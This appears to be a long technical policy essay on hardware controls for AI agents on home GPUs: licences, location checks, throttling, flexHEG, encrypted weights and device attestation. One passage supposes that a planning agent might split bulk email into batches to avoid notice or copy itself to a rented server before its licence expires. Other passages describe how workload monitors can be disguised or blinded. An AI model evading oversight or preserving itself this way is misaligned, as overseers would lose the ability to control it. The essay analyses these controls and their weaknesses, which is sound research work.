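A location check does not stop an agent on its own. If a home GPU answered a ping every hour, the agent would keep running whatever the result, and Avellar describes such checks as ways to detect violations, with enforcement needed separately. The checks become a control when an authoriser grants a licence only after a satisfactory answer. IAPS calls this "region locking" and compares it to printers that reject cartridges from another region. The signed reply would also identify the chip making the request, which Petrie's main security blocks do not do.

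Location checks would be less accurate for homes than for data centres, because home connections commonly add several milliseconds of delay and landmarks would mostly stand near large data centres. If a home computer's replies always contain 8 milliseconds of unexplained delay, its location is uncertain by at least 800 km, wherever the landmarks are. This would not matter in Kansas City, which is more than 1,000 km from any border, if there were a landmark in the same city. But with the same delay, an honest owner in Hanoi, which is less than 150 km from China, could never pass a test that required proof that the chip was outside China. An owner who sends all traffic through a VPN server abroad would have similar trouble, because the detour delays every reply.

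A lack of response is also harder to interpret when the chip is in a home computer. Burga argues that smugglers can't take their chips offline, because a chip that stops responding attracts attention. This argument is reasonable for data centres, where chips run day and night, but people switch home computers off. If the authority ignored missed responses, any owner could avoid the check by blocking the pings. Penalising them would force owners to connect their computers to the internet regularly, including those who run an agent at home in order to keep it offline.

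Burga calls the method fully privacy-preserving because it places a chip only within an area tens to hundreds of miles wide and sends no private data. This is true of the timing measurement, but the server that receives a chip's reply also learns which chip sent it, when, and from what internet address. The address usually identifies the internet provider and often the town, and the provider can match it to a customer. A chip registry could also link the chip to its buyer's name.

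How much the pings reveal about an owner depends heavily on how often they are sent. Burga's draft rule gives monthly checks as an example, and twelve records a year would reveal little about the owner's habits. Hourly checks would produce up to 8,760 records a year, enough to show when the owner usually goes to bed, when the house is empty for two weeks and when the computer moves to a new address. Even these records would not show which model the computer runs, what the agent does or whether there is an agent at all. The kind of data that Fleet Intelligence collects would come closer to showing this, since heavy GPU use at four every morning probably doesn't come from a game.

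Most people already give their phone company a more detailed record of their movements than a chip's ping record would contain. The ping record would differ mainly in who received it, since it could go to the body that decides whether the chip may keep working. IAPS says its mechanisms would not allow "invasive, unilateral monitoring" and would let owners make verifiable claims about where their chips are. That description is accurate as long as an owner can decline to answer a ping and keep using the chip.

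## Limits on how much and how fast a chip computes

An authoriser could limit a chip without shutting it off. It could ration the operations the chip performs, restrict how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips, or slow the chip while it works. Researchers proposed the first two mainly to prevent large training runs, and in that form neither would do much to an agent on one machine. Slowing the chip would affect such an agent directly, and Nvidia has already tried a version of this on gaming cards.

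### Budgets of operations

A budget could take the form of a licence like Petrie's, with a meter that counts clock cycles or something else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists other options, including arithmetic operations, energy, and data moving to memory and to other chips. The H100 already counts several of these, but Ansari points out that its counters exist for debugging and can be accessed through firmware, which makes them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat.

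What the chip counts matters at home because the same card may run both the agent and games. Clock cycles are easy to count, but games use them too, so an evening of play would use up part of the agent's allowance. Counting only matrix multiplication, the main arithmetic in a language model, would be fairer, although some games would still use the allowance because Nvidia's gaming cards also run neural networks to sharpen the picture.

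For training, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes caps that automatically halt a chip after a set number of operations. A developer could get around these caps by splitting a large training run into many small ones. One remedy is for each chip to attach a receipt to its results showing how much computing produced them, so that an auditor can add up the operations behind a finished model.

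A per-chip computing budget sized for training would barely restrict a home agent. If a developer spread a run of 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, over 10,000 chips, each chip would perform 10²¹. A data-centre chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would use up that budget in about a month. An agent that processed ten million tokens a day with a 30-billion-parameter model would take more than four and a half years. Even if the developer used 100,000 chips and the regulator cut each chip's budget to a tenth, the agent's budget would last over five months.

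An authoriser could also choose a much smaller number. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents already in use, applies the budget to the agent itself. Each licence specifies a model, an amount of computing, a period and a policy. A slow governance process decides whether to sign the licence. A circuit on the accelerator then meters the agent's computing and enforces the licence's hard limit, without needing a network connection. If the agent in the example above received a tenth of its usual ten million tokens and worked steadily from midnight, it would run out at 2.24 am.

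The proposal allows budgets to be measured in operations, running time, tokens or uses of a tool such as a browser. Limits on tokens and tool uses are harder for a chip to enforce than limits on operations, because the agent's software counts tokens and tool uses, and the chip would have to verify that nobody had altered that software.

### Caps on the links between chips

Large training runs depend on fast links between chips, because the thousands of chips training one model repeatedly exchange corrections to its parameters. For a model with 30 billion parameters, a full set of corrections at two bytes each comes to 60 gigabytes. An H100's links can carry about 900 gigabytes a second, so the transfer takes less than a tenth of a second. Under a cap of 1 gigabyte a second, it would take a minute, and the chips would spend most of their time waiting.

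That figure comes from a request for comment in which the US Bureau of Industry and Security raised the idea of capping communication outside an authorised group of chips. O'Gara and colleagues compare two designs. In a "fixed set", each chip communicates at full speed only with the others in its group. With an "adjustable cap", chips identify one another cryptographically, and a regulator can raise or lower the number that may connect.

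Neither design affects an agent on a single GPU, which exchanges no data with other GPUs, and either would have little effect on an agent that runs on two. To run Llama 3.3, which is slightly too large for one RTX 5090, an owner could put half of its layers on each of two cards. For every token, the first card would send the second 8,192 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes. At 50 tokens a second, this is less than 1 megabyte a second, roughly a thousandth of what the cap allows.

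Caps on the bandwidth between chips may not limit training for long. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites work at Google DeepMind that achieved comparable results when training large models with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. According to Ansari, startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Ansari found no published estimate of a cap that would prevent frontier training but still allow legitimate scientific computing.

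The failure of link caps could lead to controls on home users' hardware. O'Gara and colleagues expect decentralised training to weaken link caps much more than licences and location checks, and warn that it could greatly increase the number of people whose hardware matters to regulators. If thousands of scattered gaming cards could train a dangerous model together, a regulator would have a reason to control each card. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to do so, since some customers have bought gaming GPUs in bulk for AI training, in breach of Nvidia's terms.

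### Slowing a chip while it runs

In July 2026, Ma and Forzani, engineers at Princeton University, published the most detailed study of throttling a running chip, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*. They wanted a milder response than a full shutdown for cases where nobody can be sure that an AI system is misbehaving. They simulated an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU, and reduced different parts of its memory system to measure how much language models slowed down.

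A language model processes many tokens of the prompt together in a phase called prefill, then writes the answer one token at a time in a phase called decode. The two phases respond to different limits because they use memory differently. During prefill, the chip reuses the same data many times and keeps it in the L2 cache, a store of fast memory that all its cores share. With a smaller cache, the chip has to fetch the data repeatedly from slower memory. During decode, the chip does little arithmetic with each piece of data, so it has too little other work to fill the time when the cache is slow to respond.

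Ma and Forzani tested ten limits and chose four. The table gives the loss of speed at the deepest cut they tried and the number of flip-flops (circuits that store one bit) each limit would add to the chip.

| Limit at its deepest setting | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 cache capacity cut to one eighth | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| L2 cache delay increased eightfold | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
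| L2 cache response rate cut to one eighth | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Access to each core's shared memory cut to one eighth | 63% | 17% | None |

Another way of shrinking the cache cost prefill 71%, but they rejected it because its effect was erratic. The circuits are tiny by the standards of a chip with tens of billions of transistors, and they can change level in a single clock cycle. The slowest limit to take full effect needed about 80,000 cycles, or 57 microseconds at the A100's clock speed. (The paper gives 50 milliseconds, which appears to be a slip.)

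Ma and Forzani also ran six programs unrelated to language models, including graphics and scientific computing, and found that limiting the L2 cache slowed them far less than it slowed the models. Switching off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly everything. An owner who also plays games would care about this difference, although the six programs were standard samples and not commercial games.

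The 80% figure for decode is less certain to hold for a personal agent. The simulation handled 128 requests at once, as a company's server might, while a home agent usually handles one. It also assumed at most 4,096 tokens of earlier text per request, but agents often use much more, and the part of the model that retrieves information from that text was far less sensitive to cache delays. The results are good evidence that a manufacturer could cheaply build an effective throttle, but only a rough indication of how much it would slow a gaming card.

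The study also rests on two large assumptions. Ma and Forzani assume that neither a person nor an AI can alter the chip's circuits, even if an adversary has the chip in hand. They also leave it to other researchers to work out how to detect misbehaviour. The command to slow down might come from a detector on the chip, which would require a better understanding of what models are doing, or from an outside authority that signs the command. An owner could block an outside command, so that version would in practice need an expiring licence, as in RAND's offline licensing.

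### An agent at one fifth of its speed

Suppose a home agent writes 50 tokens a second and a throttle cuts this by 80%, to 10. The token counts below are illustrative, and the times exclude reading and waiting for websites.

| Task | Tokens written | At 50 a second | At 10 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying to a short email | 300 | 6 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Thinking before a spoken answer | 500 | 10 seconds | 50 seconds |
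| Buying tickets on a busy website | 10,000 | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 16 minutes 40 seconds |
| Sorting a mailbox overnight | 200,000 | 1 hour 7 minutes | 5 hours 33 minutes |
| Writing a large program | 2,000,000 | 11 hours | 2 days 8 hours |

At 10 tokens a second, the agent could still handle the email and the mailbox, because nobody is waiting for them. It could also watch for an apartment or a price drop, which takes little writing. Ordinary chat would remain usable, since most people read more slowly than that. A spoken conversation would not work if the agent had to think for 50 seconds before each reply, and the ticket site might cancel the order before the agent finished it. The agent could still write the program, but an owner who wanted to check and correct it along the way might give up.

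The effect of the lower speed also depends on how busy the agent was before. An agent that wrote for four hours a day would now need twenty hours to do the same work, so it could still keep up. One that wrote for six hours a day would need thirty, and would fall further behind every day.

The owner could recover much of the lost speed by using a smaller model. Writing speed on a home GPU depends largely on how many parameters the chip reads for each token, so a model with 6 billion parameters might run about five times as fast as one with 30 billion. Ma and Forzani consider this a success for the throttle, because a weaker model should be less dangerous, but it also means worse answers for an owner who has done nothing wrong.

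A throttle also gives little protection against short harmful actions. An agent could write the instruction for a bank transfer, or a command to delete a folder, in fewer than 100 tokens, which would take up to ten seconds at the lower speed instead of two. Throttling is more useful against long operations, such as searching a network for weaknesses, because it gives people time to notice.

### Nvidia's cryptocurrency-mining limiter

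In 2021, Nvidia limited one kind of computation, mining Ethereum, on a gaming graphics card. Ethereum is a cryptocurrency that then paid people for solving computational puzzles, and miners were buying gaming cards in bulk. Smith and Cutress (2021), in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, put the earnings of one RTX 3090 at about $15 a day. Gamers struggled to find cards, so Nvidia halved the mining speed of its next model, the RTX 3060, which went on sale on 25 February.

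Nvidia explained in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the driver, the software that connects the card to the operating system, would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060*, considered this fairly easy because the algorithm consists almost entirely of reading memory at random addresses, unlike games and even other heavy computing tasks. Smith had not seen the limiter act on anything else. According to ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining*, it also ignored cryptocurrencies with different algorithms.

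The limiter therefore barely affected people who only played games, but it halved the mining income of owners who mined between games. At the rate Smith and Cutress give for the 3090, an unrestricted RTX 3080 would have earned about $12 a day and a limited one about $6. The security company Sophos records complaints from such owners that the limiter was unfair. TechSpot's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance* reports that a supposed tool for removing the limiter turned out to be malware.

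Nvidia extended the limiter to three more models in May 2021, but only to newly made cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate". Smith and Cutress had already explained that Nvidia could not limit older cards because their owners could keep using the drivers they had.

An Nvidia spokesman had said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limiter. The limiter lasted less than a month before Nvidia accidentally released a driver without the full restriction, as Smith (2021) reports in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*. Cards shipped from mid-May did not work with older drivers, and this version of the limiter lasted longer. In February 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen more than a terabyte of Nvidia's data. *Hackers who stole data from Nvidia demand the chipmaker remove cryptomining limitations*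 (Web3 Is Going Just Great, 2022) reports that the group asked for the removal of the limiter instead of the usual ransom money.

In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced that its software could restore full speed on some cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022). The revised limiter had lasted about a year. Ethereum ended mining that September, and Nvidia dropped the limiter in October without mentioning it in the release notes, as TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reports.

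The episode is good evidence that a manufacturer can slow one kind of work on a home card without slowing the rest. Doing the same for language models would be harder. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training in data centres with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against people who disguise their work. Even a perfect classifier would recognise only the type of computing. A personal agent, a private chatbot and an offline translator can all run the same model, so a limiter aimed at agents would slow all three.

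Some home cards already have a permanent limit on AI work. To comply with US export restrictions, Nvidia sold a version of its best gaming card in China, the RTX 5090D V2, with a quarter less memory and memory bandwidth than the earlier RTX 5090D. The price stayed at $2,299, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 limits AI performance even more*. Jon Peddie Research's *Second best not good enough says China* adds that Nvidia locked the card's AI speed in firmware, and that China later banned the card. A 30-billion-parameter model still fits in its 24 gigabytes, though the lower bandwidth might make an agent write up to a quarter more slowly. Buyers could read the memory and bandwidth figures before they paid, but an authoriser who controlled a throttle could change the speed of a card they already owned.

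## Halting an agent versus steering it

Licences and throttles determine whether an agent runs and how fast. An owner might worry more about someone using the chip to change what the agent does, such as making it refuse certain questions or favour certain shops. A chip handles only the agent's arithmetic, which gives an outsider little information to use in steering the agent. Steering becomes practical once the chip accepts only software approved by someone other than the owner.

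### What the hardware can detect

Suppose an agent writes 300 tokens to thank a friend and later 300 tokens to trick a stranger out of money. The GPU reads the same parameters from memory and does nearly the same arithmetic both times, so its power use, temperature and memory traffic would look almost identical.

Such readings do reveal the broad kind of computing. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier on nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, taken once a second. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine GPU models, including the RTX 5090. Training stands out because each step also works backwards through the model to calculate corrections, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari also tested the classifier against 20 families of disguise,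 a kind of systematic test that Ansari had found missing two months earlier. Detection fell below 90% for five families, and to 43% for the hardest.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of an H200, a data-centre GPU, recorded the current during permitted work, and flagged whatever looked different. The monitor caught all 188 bursts of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. This method needs no list of forbidden activities, so a verifier could use it to hold a chip to one declared job. But the test used a single small model, and an operator who ran training during the initial recording could leave the monitor unable to detect it later, without setting off any alarm.

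Neither method detects what an agent is trying to achieve. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives the example of a chip searching a computer system for weaknesses. The computation is the same whether the user means to repair them or exploit them.

A device that could read everything entering and leaving the chip could reveal somewhat more about an agent's task. An agent's words pass through the GPU as numbers, and the table for turning them back into text is public for most open-weight models. The device could use that table to recover a request such as "find flaws in this program", though the text might not show whose program it was.

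### Five powers over an agent

The table ranks what an override could do, from the bluntest power to the most precise.

| Power | Effect on a home agent | What the chip needs | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | It does nothing | A licence check in firmware or circuits | Detailed designs, but Ansari found no working prototype |
| Slow | It does the same work later, or worse work with a smaller model | Adjustable limits on memory or computing | Nvidia sold cards that slowed Ethereum mining; Ma and Forzani simulated limits for language models |
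| Report | None directly | Counters, and a protected way to read and sign them | Nvidia GPUs have the counters; the protection still needs research |
| Admit only approved software | It runs only if somebody has approved its model | A processor that checks software before the accelerator runs it | Chips check their own firmware this way; for AI models it is at the research stage |
| Alter | It behaves differently | Control of the approved list and of updates, or a way to write to the chip's memory | The parts exist separately; the flexHEG reports describe no complete system |

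It is possible to stop a chip without knowing anything about the agent running on it, but changing the agent in a chosen way requires knowing a good deal about it. Reporting ranks above slowing because it gives an authoriser information to act on, even though the agent carries on as before.

On a home computer, reporting currently depends on the owner's honesty. Rahman and Tajdari's method works against a chip's owner only if the hardware prevents the owner from disabling, changing or faking the readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) likewise recommends that researchers focus on tamper-resistant ways to read the counters and on signed reports.

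An outsider might also alter an agent directly. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small general-purpose cores on each GPU, and some of them power a management processor with full access to the chip, including its memory controllers (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). Whoever signs that processor's firmware could in principle add a routine that changes an agent's instructions on their way to the model. Editing the model itself would be harder, because that would require working out which of 30 billion parameters to change to get a particular new behaviour.

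An owner might catch such tampering by running the same request with the same settings on a different machine and comparing the answers. Petrie and Aarne consider hidden controls a danger that a good design must exclude, so they want outsiders to be able to audit the hardware.

### How flexHEG would check rules

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, is the most developed proposal for a chip that does more than stop. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a small secure processor, called the guarantee processor in later papers, that sits beside the AI accelerator. An "interlock" routes instructions and data through this processor on their way to the accelerator. The processor checks them against a set of rules, blocks any that break them, and can issue a signed receipt for the work it allows.

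Both chips sit inside a sealed enclosure. If sensors detect someone opening it, the device wipes its secret keys and can destroy the accelerator, for example by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses. This would be awkward for a home graphics card, because its owner may want to open it to replace a fan.

The processor checks the rules locally, so it need not send anyone a record of the owner's work, but it does need occasional updates. Under the 2024 design, a chip might have to install new firmware every three months or stop working, and a minimum number of authorised parties would have to sign each update. Owners who found an update too strict might be able to return to the baseline ruleset.

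The hard part is turning a policy into something the processor can check. Petrie and Aarne consider several methods:

- The processor could keep detailed logs for human auditors.
- It could scan code and usage patterns for signs of forbidden work.
- Developers could declare each operation, and the processor could recalculate random samples to confirm the declarations.
- The chip could accept work only through a restricted programming framework.
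- A language model running on the device could review the logs, looking for attempts at disguise.

Recalculating samples need not take much hardware. The guarantee processor would need about 1/192 of an Nvidia Blackwell chip's computing power to double-check one of the chip's 192 main processing units. But a single home GPU provides the processor with less information than a cluster does. Petrie and Aarne warn that each accelerator, viewed alone, may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplication, and they rely heavily on the traffic between accelerators to establish what a large job is for.

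David Dalrymple's original idea protected owners more than later versions did. No authority would have needed to know who owned a chip or where it was, and the rules would have limited what future rules could demand. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concludes that this is probably infeasible, at least for early versions. The processor can't observe malicious intent, so authorities would need some information from outside the chip. It is also hard to define a "kill switch" or "backdoor" precisely enough for firmware to reject every future update that contains one. The report therefore treats enforcement as optional and gives more weight to letting owners prove claims about their own chips.

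FlexHEG remains largely a design. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, aimed for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. One prototype measures a chip's power use in fine detail, but Ansari still rated flexHEG as needing research in April 2026. Petrie and Aarne estimate that, once a manufacturer starts work, chips with built-in flexHEG would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. Petrie and colleagues meant it to run on powerful accelerators in data centres, "not on anyone's personal devices". However, the design would work in much the same way in a gaming card, and some of its rules apply to running models, as a home agent does.

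### Weights that run only on approved chips

One of those rules would require developers to encrypt a model's weights so that only flexHEG chips can run them. For this purpose a key pair works differently from the way it does in signing. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, and only the holder of the private key can open it. The reports leave the details open, but with standard encryption the exchange might go like this:

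1. Each flexHEG chip holds a private key that never leaves its enclosure.
2. The model's supplier encrypts the weights with a secret number and publishes the encrypted file.
3. An owner downloads the file, and the owner's chip sends the supplier an attestation of its firmware and rules.
4. If the supplier accepts the attestation, it locks the secret number with that chip's public key and sends it over.
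5. The secure processor recovers the number, decrypts the weights inside the enclosure and applies the rules while the model runs.

The owner never gets a readable copy of the weights and so can't copy them to an ordinary GPU, retrain them or remove a built-in safeguard. A supplier could make the model available to every flexHEG chip or only to its customers' chips.

Owners could gain from this. AI companies keep their strongest models on their own servers partly because anyone with the weights could copy them. A company could send such a model to a customer's machine if the weights were encrypted. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* envisages "guaranteed, private access" for end users. A home agent could then use a better model without sending its owner's letters and bank statements to a data centre.

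*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) favors hardware controls over limits on releasing open weights, because such limits would hurt countries that lack the computing power to train their own models. It cites an experiment in which researchers compromised a model's safety training with only ten examples, for under $0.20. Encrypting the weights would block that kind of retraining on the owner's machine, but it wouldn't affect unencrypted weights that people have already downloaded.

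To control those, a chip would have to reject models as well. Petrie and colleagues propose that inference chips refuse to run any model above a certain size, or trained with more than a certain amount of computing, without a receipt showing that it had passed particular tests. Gomes lists a milder version, in which unapproved work could use only a limited amount of computing.

A chip that can block unapproved models can be used to steer agents as well as halt them. Suppose a future gaming card runs models above 10 billion parameters only if an authority has approved them, and the authority has approved twelve. Someone whose agent uses a thirteenth has to replace that model with one of the twelve or with one small enough not to need approval. So does someone who has retrained an approved model on their own letters, because retraining changes the file's hash, which then no longer matches the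 approved one. The authority therefore decides which large models an agent on that card may use, without editing anyone's agent.

It could also change agents over time. If approvals expired every three months, the authority could require the supplier to add a new refusal or a preference for certain sources before renewing a model's approval. Permanent approvals would prevent this, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls them risky because a model's dangers may emerge long after its release.

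Approving a model still leaves the owner considerable freedom, because how an agent acts also depends on its written instructions, stored memories and tools. The same approved model could serve as a patient tutor or a ruthless negotiator. An authority that wanted closer control could approve only complete packages of model, instructions and tools, but it would then have to review millions of personal set-ups or limit everyone to a few standard ones. It would also be hard to certify a model's goals. The chip might verify that developers trained a model to follow a particular written constitution, but how to do this in practice is an open problem, and models may not have precisely defined goals to verify.

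Owners could try to avoid a size limit by combining several small models into one system. To prevent this, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that the chip might require an authenticated connection between a particular human user and a particular model, so that nobody could pass off one model's output as a person's request. On a home computer, a strict version of this rule would reduce an agent to a chatbot, because an agent gets most of its input from web pages, mailboxes and its own earlier steps.

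### Using the threat of a halt

An authoriser that can't alter an agent may still be able to make the agent's owner alter it. For example, it could announce that it won't renew the licence of anyone whose agent sends bulk emails. The owner then has a reason to change the agent's instructions, and the chip needs no information about emails. Petrie and Aarne describe a more formal version, in which an owner receives a new licence only after auditors have seen evidence that the chip's use followed the rules.

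A rough rule shows when such a threat should work. The owner will probably obey if

cost of obeying < chance of a halt after disobeying × loss from a halt

Suppose the chance of a halt is 10%. If a halt would force the owner to buy a new card for $2,500, the expected loss is $250, so the owner should obey any demand that costs less than that. If the agent earns $200 a day and would take 60 days to replace, the expected loss is $1,200. If the owner could move the agent to a second computer with half an hour's work worth $20, the expected loss is only $2, so the threat gives the owner little reason to obey.

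The ability to move an agent to other hardware therefore matters more than almost anything else. A 30-billion-parameter model compressed to 15 gigabytes takes about 30 seconds to copy to a fast external drive, and the agent's instructions and memories usually take up far less space. An owner who has a spare GPU that needs no licence, or rents one abroad, can restart the agent there. If only one chip could decrypt the weights, the owner could not do this, even if the supplier had encrypted them only to prevent theft.

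The chance of a halt depends on what the authoriser can find out and whether it can act on one chip at a time. The hardware reveals little, so most of the evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as a bank, a website or the target of a fraud. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes that licences can respond to actions that nobody could observe on the chip. But if the licensing system doesn't identify individual chips, as in Petrie's main embedded design, the authoriser could punish one owner only by halting everyone's chips. Few owners would believe it would do that over a batch of emails. The threat also fails if the authoriser is likely to halt the chip even if the owner obeys, since obedience would then gain the owner nothing.

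The threat of a halt might influence the agent as well as the owner. An agent can't finish a task if its chip stops, so a halt is an obstacle to almost any goal that takes time. An agent that plans ahead and knows its chip could be halted for sending bulk email might decline to send one even when its owner asks. The threat would have this effect only if the agent expected the authoriser to find out, gave weight to work it could do later, and had no other chip to run on.

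This is an argument about planning, not an experimental result, and planning could just as well lead to worse behaviour. The same agent might split the bulk email into small batches to avoid notice, or copy itself to a rented server before its licence expired. An agent that considers only its current request would not respond to the threat.

### A model supplier's quieter power

A company that hosts an agent can steer it without threats. OpenAI could change the model or the hidden instructions behind a Dot between one request and the next, and its user would see only the replies, which vary anyway. If a change raised a hosted agent's bookings with one hotel chain from 30% to 35% of the total, the user would need about 1,400 bookings from before the change and 1,400 from after it to detect the difference reliably with a standard statistical test.

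The owner of a self-hosted agent with ordinary open weights can check the hash of the weights file to confirm that nobody has changed it. The supplier may have trained a bias into the model, but can't add one later without giving the owner a new file. If an authoriser halts the chip, the owner will notice the next time they ask the agent for something, and can complain, go to court or warn others. A deep throttle would be nearly as obvious, though an owner might blame a 10% slowdown on a busy computer.

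Encrypted weights would restore some of the supplier's hidden power. The owner could still confirm that the encrypted file had not changed, but could not examine the parameters in it or in any new version. Attestation might help. According to Petrie and Aarne, the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on credible records of how a developer trained a model, which an auditor could check on the owner's behalf.

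Without such a check, an owner who distrusted an update could keep the old version only until its approval expired. After that, they would have to accept changes they couldn't inspect, switch to another approved model, or find a chip without the restriction.

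## How device attestation locks out modified machines

An owner who finds an unrestricted chip can run any model on it, but the agent still has to deal with computers that belong to banks, shops and government offices. Those services can require proof of what software a device runs and refuse access if they don't accept that software, even though the device itself still works. This already happens to some people who replace their phone's operating system. They can still make calls and browse the web, but they may not be able to pay with the phone in a shop.

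### How a device proves what it runs

A service can't simply ask the operating system, because a modified one could give a false answer. Remote attestation takes the answer from a protected part of the hardware that the operating system can't rewrite. It usually works like this:

1. At the factory, the maker puts a private key in the protected hardware and signs a certificate vouching for that key.
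2. When the device starts, each program takes a hash of the next one before handing over to it, and the protected hardware records the hashes.
3. The service sends the device a nonce, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
4. The protected hardware signs a report containing the nonce and the record of the start-up.
5. The service checks the certificate and the signature, compares the record with the software it accepts, and admits or refuses the device.

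The hardware does not store the hashes as a list that someone could edit. It keeps a single value and updates it with each program:

new value = hash(old value + hash of the next program)

Software can add to this value but can't set it back until the device restarts. If an owner replaces the second of five programs, the value differs from that point on, even if the owner leaves the others alone. Personal computers keep the record in a small chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Android phones send a simpler record, which shows whether the bootloader (the program that loads the operating system) is locked and which key signed the operating system.

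Like location checks, attestation is reliable only if the private key has never left the device. A valid report also doesn't show whether the software is any good. The service decides what to accept, or leaves that decision to somebody else.

### Google's three verdicts

On Android, services can leave the device check to Google. Its Play Integrity service appeared in 2022 and fully replaced the older SafetyNet in January 2025. According to *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026), the phone gathers the evidence and sends it to Google's servers, which return a signed and encrypted verdict. The bank or shop behind the app then reads the verdict and decides what to do.

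Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* describes three levels. The last column of the table shows how they affect GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android that owners install in place of the manufacturer's version.

| Verdict | What the phone has to show | GrapheneOS |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | It is a physical Android device with a key from Google; the bootloader may be unlocked | Passes |
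| Device | The bootloader is locked and the operating system is a certified manufacturer's version | Fails |
| Strong | It meets the device level and has had security updates in the last year | Fails |

To be certified, a device must pass hundreds of Google's compatibility tests and come with Google's anti-malware software. Google defines Play Integrity's verdicts and can redefine them for phones people already own, although it points out that Play Integrity doesn't block anyone itself, because developers choose how to respond to a verdict. When Google added the one-year rule to the strong level in May 2025, it estimated that strong verdicts would fall by about 14.5% on Android 13 and later, even though the phones' owners had changed nothing. Bennett (2025), a product manager at Microsoft, announced that Intune, which companies use to control the phones that open their work mail, would enforce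 the new standard by the end of September.

Apple offers app developers a similar service, App Attest, which uses a key in the iPhone's protected processor. It causes fewer disputes about alternative operating systems because an iPhone runs only systems that Apple has signed.

### Who gets refused

Google Wallet won't make contactless payments on a phone with GrapheneOS. Users in Europe can instead use Curve Pay, PayPal in Germany or many banks' own apps, according to *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives* (Keverenge, 2026). North America, home to about 35% of GrapheneOS users, has far fewer substitutes. Some GrapheneOS users also had trouble logging in to Revolut, a financial app, in August 2026. The project complained that Revolut still supported Android 9, which dates from 2018, according to *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut*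 (Horne, 2026).

A dispute in the Netherlands shows how an app update can start blocking payments on a modified phone. Wero is a European payment system due to replace iDEAL, a common way to pay in Dutch online shops, by the end of 2027. *Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026) reports that, according to users, an October version of the bank's app began to block Wero payments intermittently on GrapheneOS, although the app still opened and showed their accounts. Users also said they could pay with Wero through Triodos and N26, so the block was one bank's choice and customers could avoid it by switching banks.

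Device attestation can block access to government apps, and citizens can't easily switch governments. Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026) records a February 2025 request that the European Union's Digital Identity Wallet drop its Play Integrity check, which shut users of GrapheneOS and of older phones out of their digital documents. The EU's age-verification app drew the same criticism in July 2025. Its developer, Scytales, replied that the app was a white-label template for others to adapt. The wiki also describes GrapheneOS users who could no longer control their cars through Volkswagen's app.

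Nobody seems to have counted the apps that refuse modified phones. The closest figures come from MacDonald and Herwig, who downloaded 125,421 Android apps in April 2025 and searched their code for references to Play Integrity or SafetyNet. About 90% referred to neither. The shares below, calculated from their counts, are for Play Integrity alone.

| Type of app | Apps searched | Share referring to Play Integrity |
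|---|---|---|
| At least a million downloads | 69,312 | 9.3% |
| Banking | 12,847 | 2.5% |
| Government | 814 | 2.0% |
| Games | 20,000 | 1.2% |

These shares are surprisingly low, which suggests that a modified phone works with the great majority of apps. They are weaker evidence of how many people are refused. The study counts a village bank's app the same as a national bank's, and more than half of the government apps had not been updated for over two and a half years. A reference in the code also doesn't prove that the app refuses anyone. Most of the references came from packages that other companies had written, such as Google's developer tools.

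### Fraud prevention and its critics

Banks and game companies have good reasons to want attestation. A criminal can alter a banking app to steal passwords, or run thousands of simulated phones to open fake accounts, and a player can modify a game to cheat. Google says that apps with Play Integrity have 80% less unauthorised usage on average than other apps (9to5Google, 2024). However, the figure compares different apps, and MacDonald and Herwig found that most apps calling Play Integrity also use other defences. Those defences probably account for some of the difference, so the figure is weak evidence for what attestation achieves alone.

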